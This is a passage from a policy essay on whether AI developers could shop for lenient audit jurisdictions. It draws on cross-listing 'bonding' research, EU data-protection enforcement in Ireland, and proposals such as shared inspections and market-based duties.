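| South Korea | Mostly the company itself | The ministry can inspect the company | No formal recognition |
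| China | The provider or a body it hires | The Cyberspace Administration | No formal recognition |

Singapore and the United States have mapped their voluntary AI frameworks onto each other, which saves companies some paperwork. But neither country has agreed to accept the other's test results, so for now a developer can't use a lenient certificate from one to meet stricter requirements in the other.

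### Why a company might choose a strict place

Developers might pay for a strict country's audit because customers will believe it, rather than seek leniency as the argument so far assumes. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover. techUK is a trade body with an interest in this market, but the idea that firms may choose strict oversight to gain credibility has also been taken seriously in finance.

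*Racing Towards the Top?* (Coffee, 2002) explains what lawyers and economists call "bonding". Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States submit to American disclosure rules, regulators and lawsuits. This makes it harder for a controlling shareholder to take money from other shareholders, so investors should pay more for the shares.

*Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2004) measured the difference using Tobin's *q*, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. At the end of 1997, foreign companies with shares traded in the United States had a *q* 16.5% higher than other companies from the same countries. The premium was 37% for those on the major exchanges. If investors valued an ordinary company at $1.20 for each dollar of its assets, they would have valued a similar one on a major American exchange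 at about $1.64.

Better companies may be more likely to list in New York, which could explain the premium. But the same economists later found that the New York premium persisted after they allowed for fixed differences between companies, and that foreign companies listing in London had no premium. In *Law and the Market* (2007), Coffee attributed the contrast between the two cities to tougher American enforcement.

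Other researchers doubt that the law is responsible. Gozzi, Levine and Schmukler (2008), in *Internationalization and the Evolution of Corporate Valuation*, followed 9,096 companies from 74 countries, some of which had listed or raised money abroad. Among those that had, *q* rose before and during the year they went abroad, then fell sharply the year after. If the cause were a lasting improvement in investor protection, *q* should not have fallen so quickly.

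Siegel (2005) found that American regulators and shareholders had rarely enforced the law effectively against foreign companies. Some Mexican insiders exploited this and went unpunished, while companies that came through a downturn with a clean record gained better access to finance. Siegel concluded that reputation explained the benefits of listing in the United States better than law did.

A 2010 Supreme Court ruling provided a more direct test by sharply reducing foreign companies' exposure to American shareholder lawsuits. If that exposure supported their share prices, the ruling should have lowered them. *What Makes the Bonding Stick?* (Licht, Poliquin and colleagues, 2018) found that prices rose or barely changed. Because the ruling left the SEC's powers largely intact, this result is stronger evidence against the value of private lawsuits than against the value of public oversight.

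The lesson for AI is that some companies will accept scrutiny if outsiders reward it, though outsiders may reward it for reasons other than the penalties behind it. Investors know what a New York listing is, but few buyers of AI could explain how an accredited tester in Singapore differs from an unaccredited one in London. A developer might also want a strict audit for the product it sells to banks and no audit for its internal models, so a developer that chooses a strict venue for one system may still be avoiding scrutiny of others.

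### What developers have done instead

Developers have avoided strict rules in other ways. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it avoided promising to use outside evaluators under the code.

In 2024 Meta withheld image-processing AI models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features there until 2025, citing EU competition law. These decisions concerned privacy and competition rules, not audits, and the companies gave up European customers in the meantime, whereas regulatory arbitrage would have let them keep those customers.

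In the United States, OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for federal law to override state AI rules. The House of Representatives voted that May for a ten-year ban on enforcing many of those rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Developers disagreed about overriding state rules, and Anthropic's Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban. Lobbying to change the rules where a company already operates is different from arbitrage, in which the company moves itself or its audit to a place with more lenient rules.

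One proposal came closer to arbitrage. While California was debating SB 53 in August 2025, OpenAI suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with CAISI, a federal agency. The EU code was fairly strict, but CAISI cannot fine a developer or block a release, so a developer could have satisfied California by dealing with a weaker supervisor. The final law allows a much narrower substitution. The state may accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least roughly as strict.

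No public record shows an AI developer moving a required audit to another country to get an easier result. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because developers have had almost no required audits to move. Contracts with evaluators are also private, so there would be little public evidence if a developer rejected a demanding foreign evaluator.

In the best-known case of interference with a foreign assessor, the White House asked developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain regained access after 17 days. The episode shows how easily an assessor without legal powers can lose access, although the developers weren't looking for leniency.

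### Ireland and European data protection

European data protection law shows what could happen if a company's audit duties depended on where it is based. Since 2018, most cross-border cases involving a company have been led by the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the regulator of a small country became responsible for protecting much of the continent's privacy.

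Critics accused Ireland of being slow and lenient. The companies had other reasons to be there, including low taxes, and most arrived before the 2018 rules, so their location doesn't prove that they chose Ireland for its regulator. Other regulators' objections are better evidence of leniency. Ireland proposed a fine of €30–50 million for WhatsApp, but the European board of regulators made it reconsider, and the final figure in 2021 was €225 million. Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's data transfers, but in 2023 the board required one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

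Where a company is based in the EU affects which regulators can easily act against it. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, when OpenAI had no EU office. Since February 2024, an Irish subsidiary has provided the service in Europe, so Ireland's regulator generally takes the lead. OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open a European office, but the change made it harder for Italy to act alone. Other regulators can still object to Irish decisions.

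The EU has avoided repeating this arrangement for the most powerful AI models. The Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, so a developer can't choose a national regulator for them by opening an office in Dublin.

### Closing the gaps

Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating similar audits in every country, but it can also let them choose a lenient country for their audit, which hardly happens today. Suppose auditors in one country catch 80% of dangerous defects and auditors in another catch 40%. If a product needs both audits, and the two miss defects independently, a dangerous defect has a 12% chance of passing. If either audit is enough, a developer can choose the weaker one and raise that chance to 60%.

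Shared inspections reduce this danger. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States jointly assess the firms that audit medical device makers, and one audit can serve all five countries. If such inspections raised the weaker auditors' detection rate from 40% to 75%, a defect's chance of passing would fall from 60% to 25%, which is still higher than with two separate audits. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the auditor, so the regulators need to keep checking auditors after first approving them.

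Common standards would make audits from different countries easier to compare, but they wouldn't ensure that auditors report unwelcome results. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business favours international standards and argues that differing national rules discourage investment.

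Tying duties to the market served is the most reliable of these remedies, because a developer can escape only by giving up customers. It needs someone local to answer to the regulator, so the EU and South Korea both require representatives. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) reports that South Korea's competition regulator has told large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint a representative by 21 January under a separate consumer law. The penalty must also be large enough to influence developers, since the loss of the European market might persuade a frontier developer to pay for an expensive audit, but a $21,000 fine won't.

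Market rules have much less effect on models that developers keep to themselves. A government generally needs power over the company, its staff or its computers to require an outside audit of those models. For most frontier models, that government is the United States or China.
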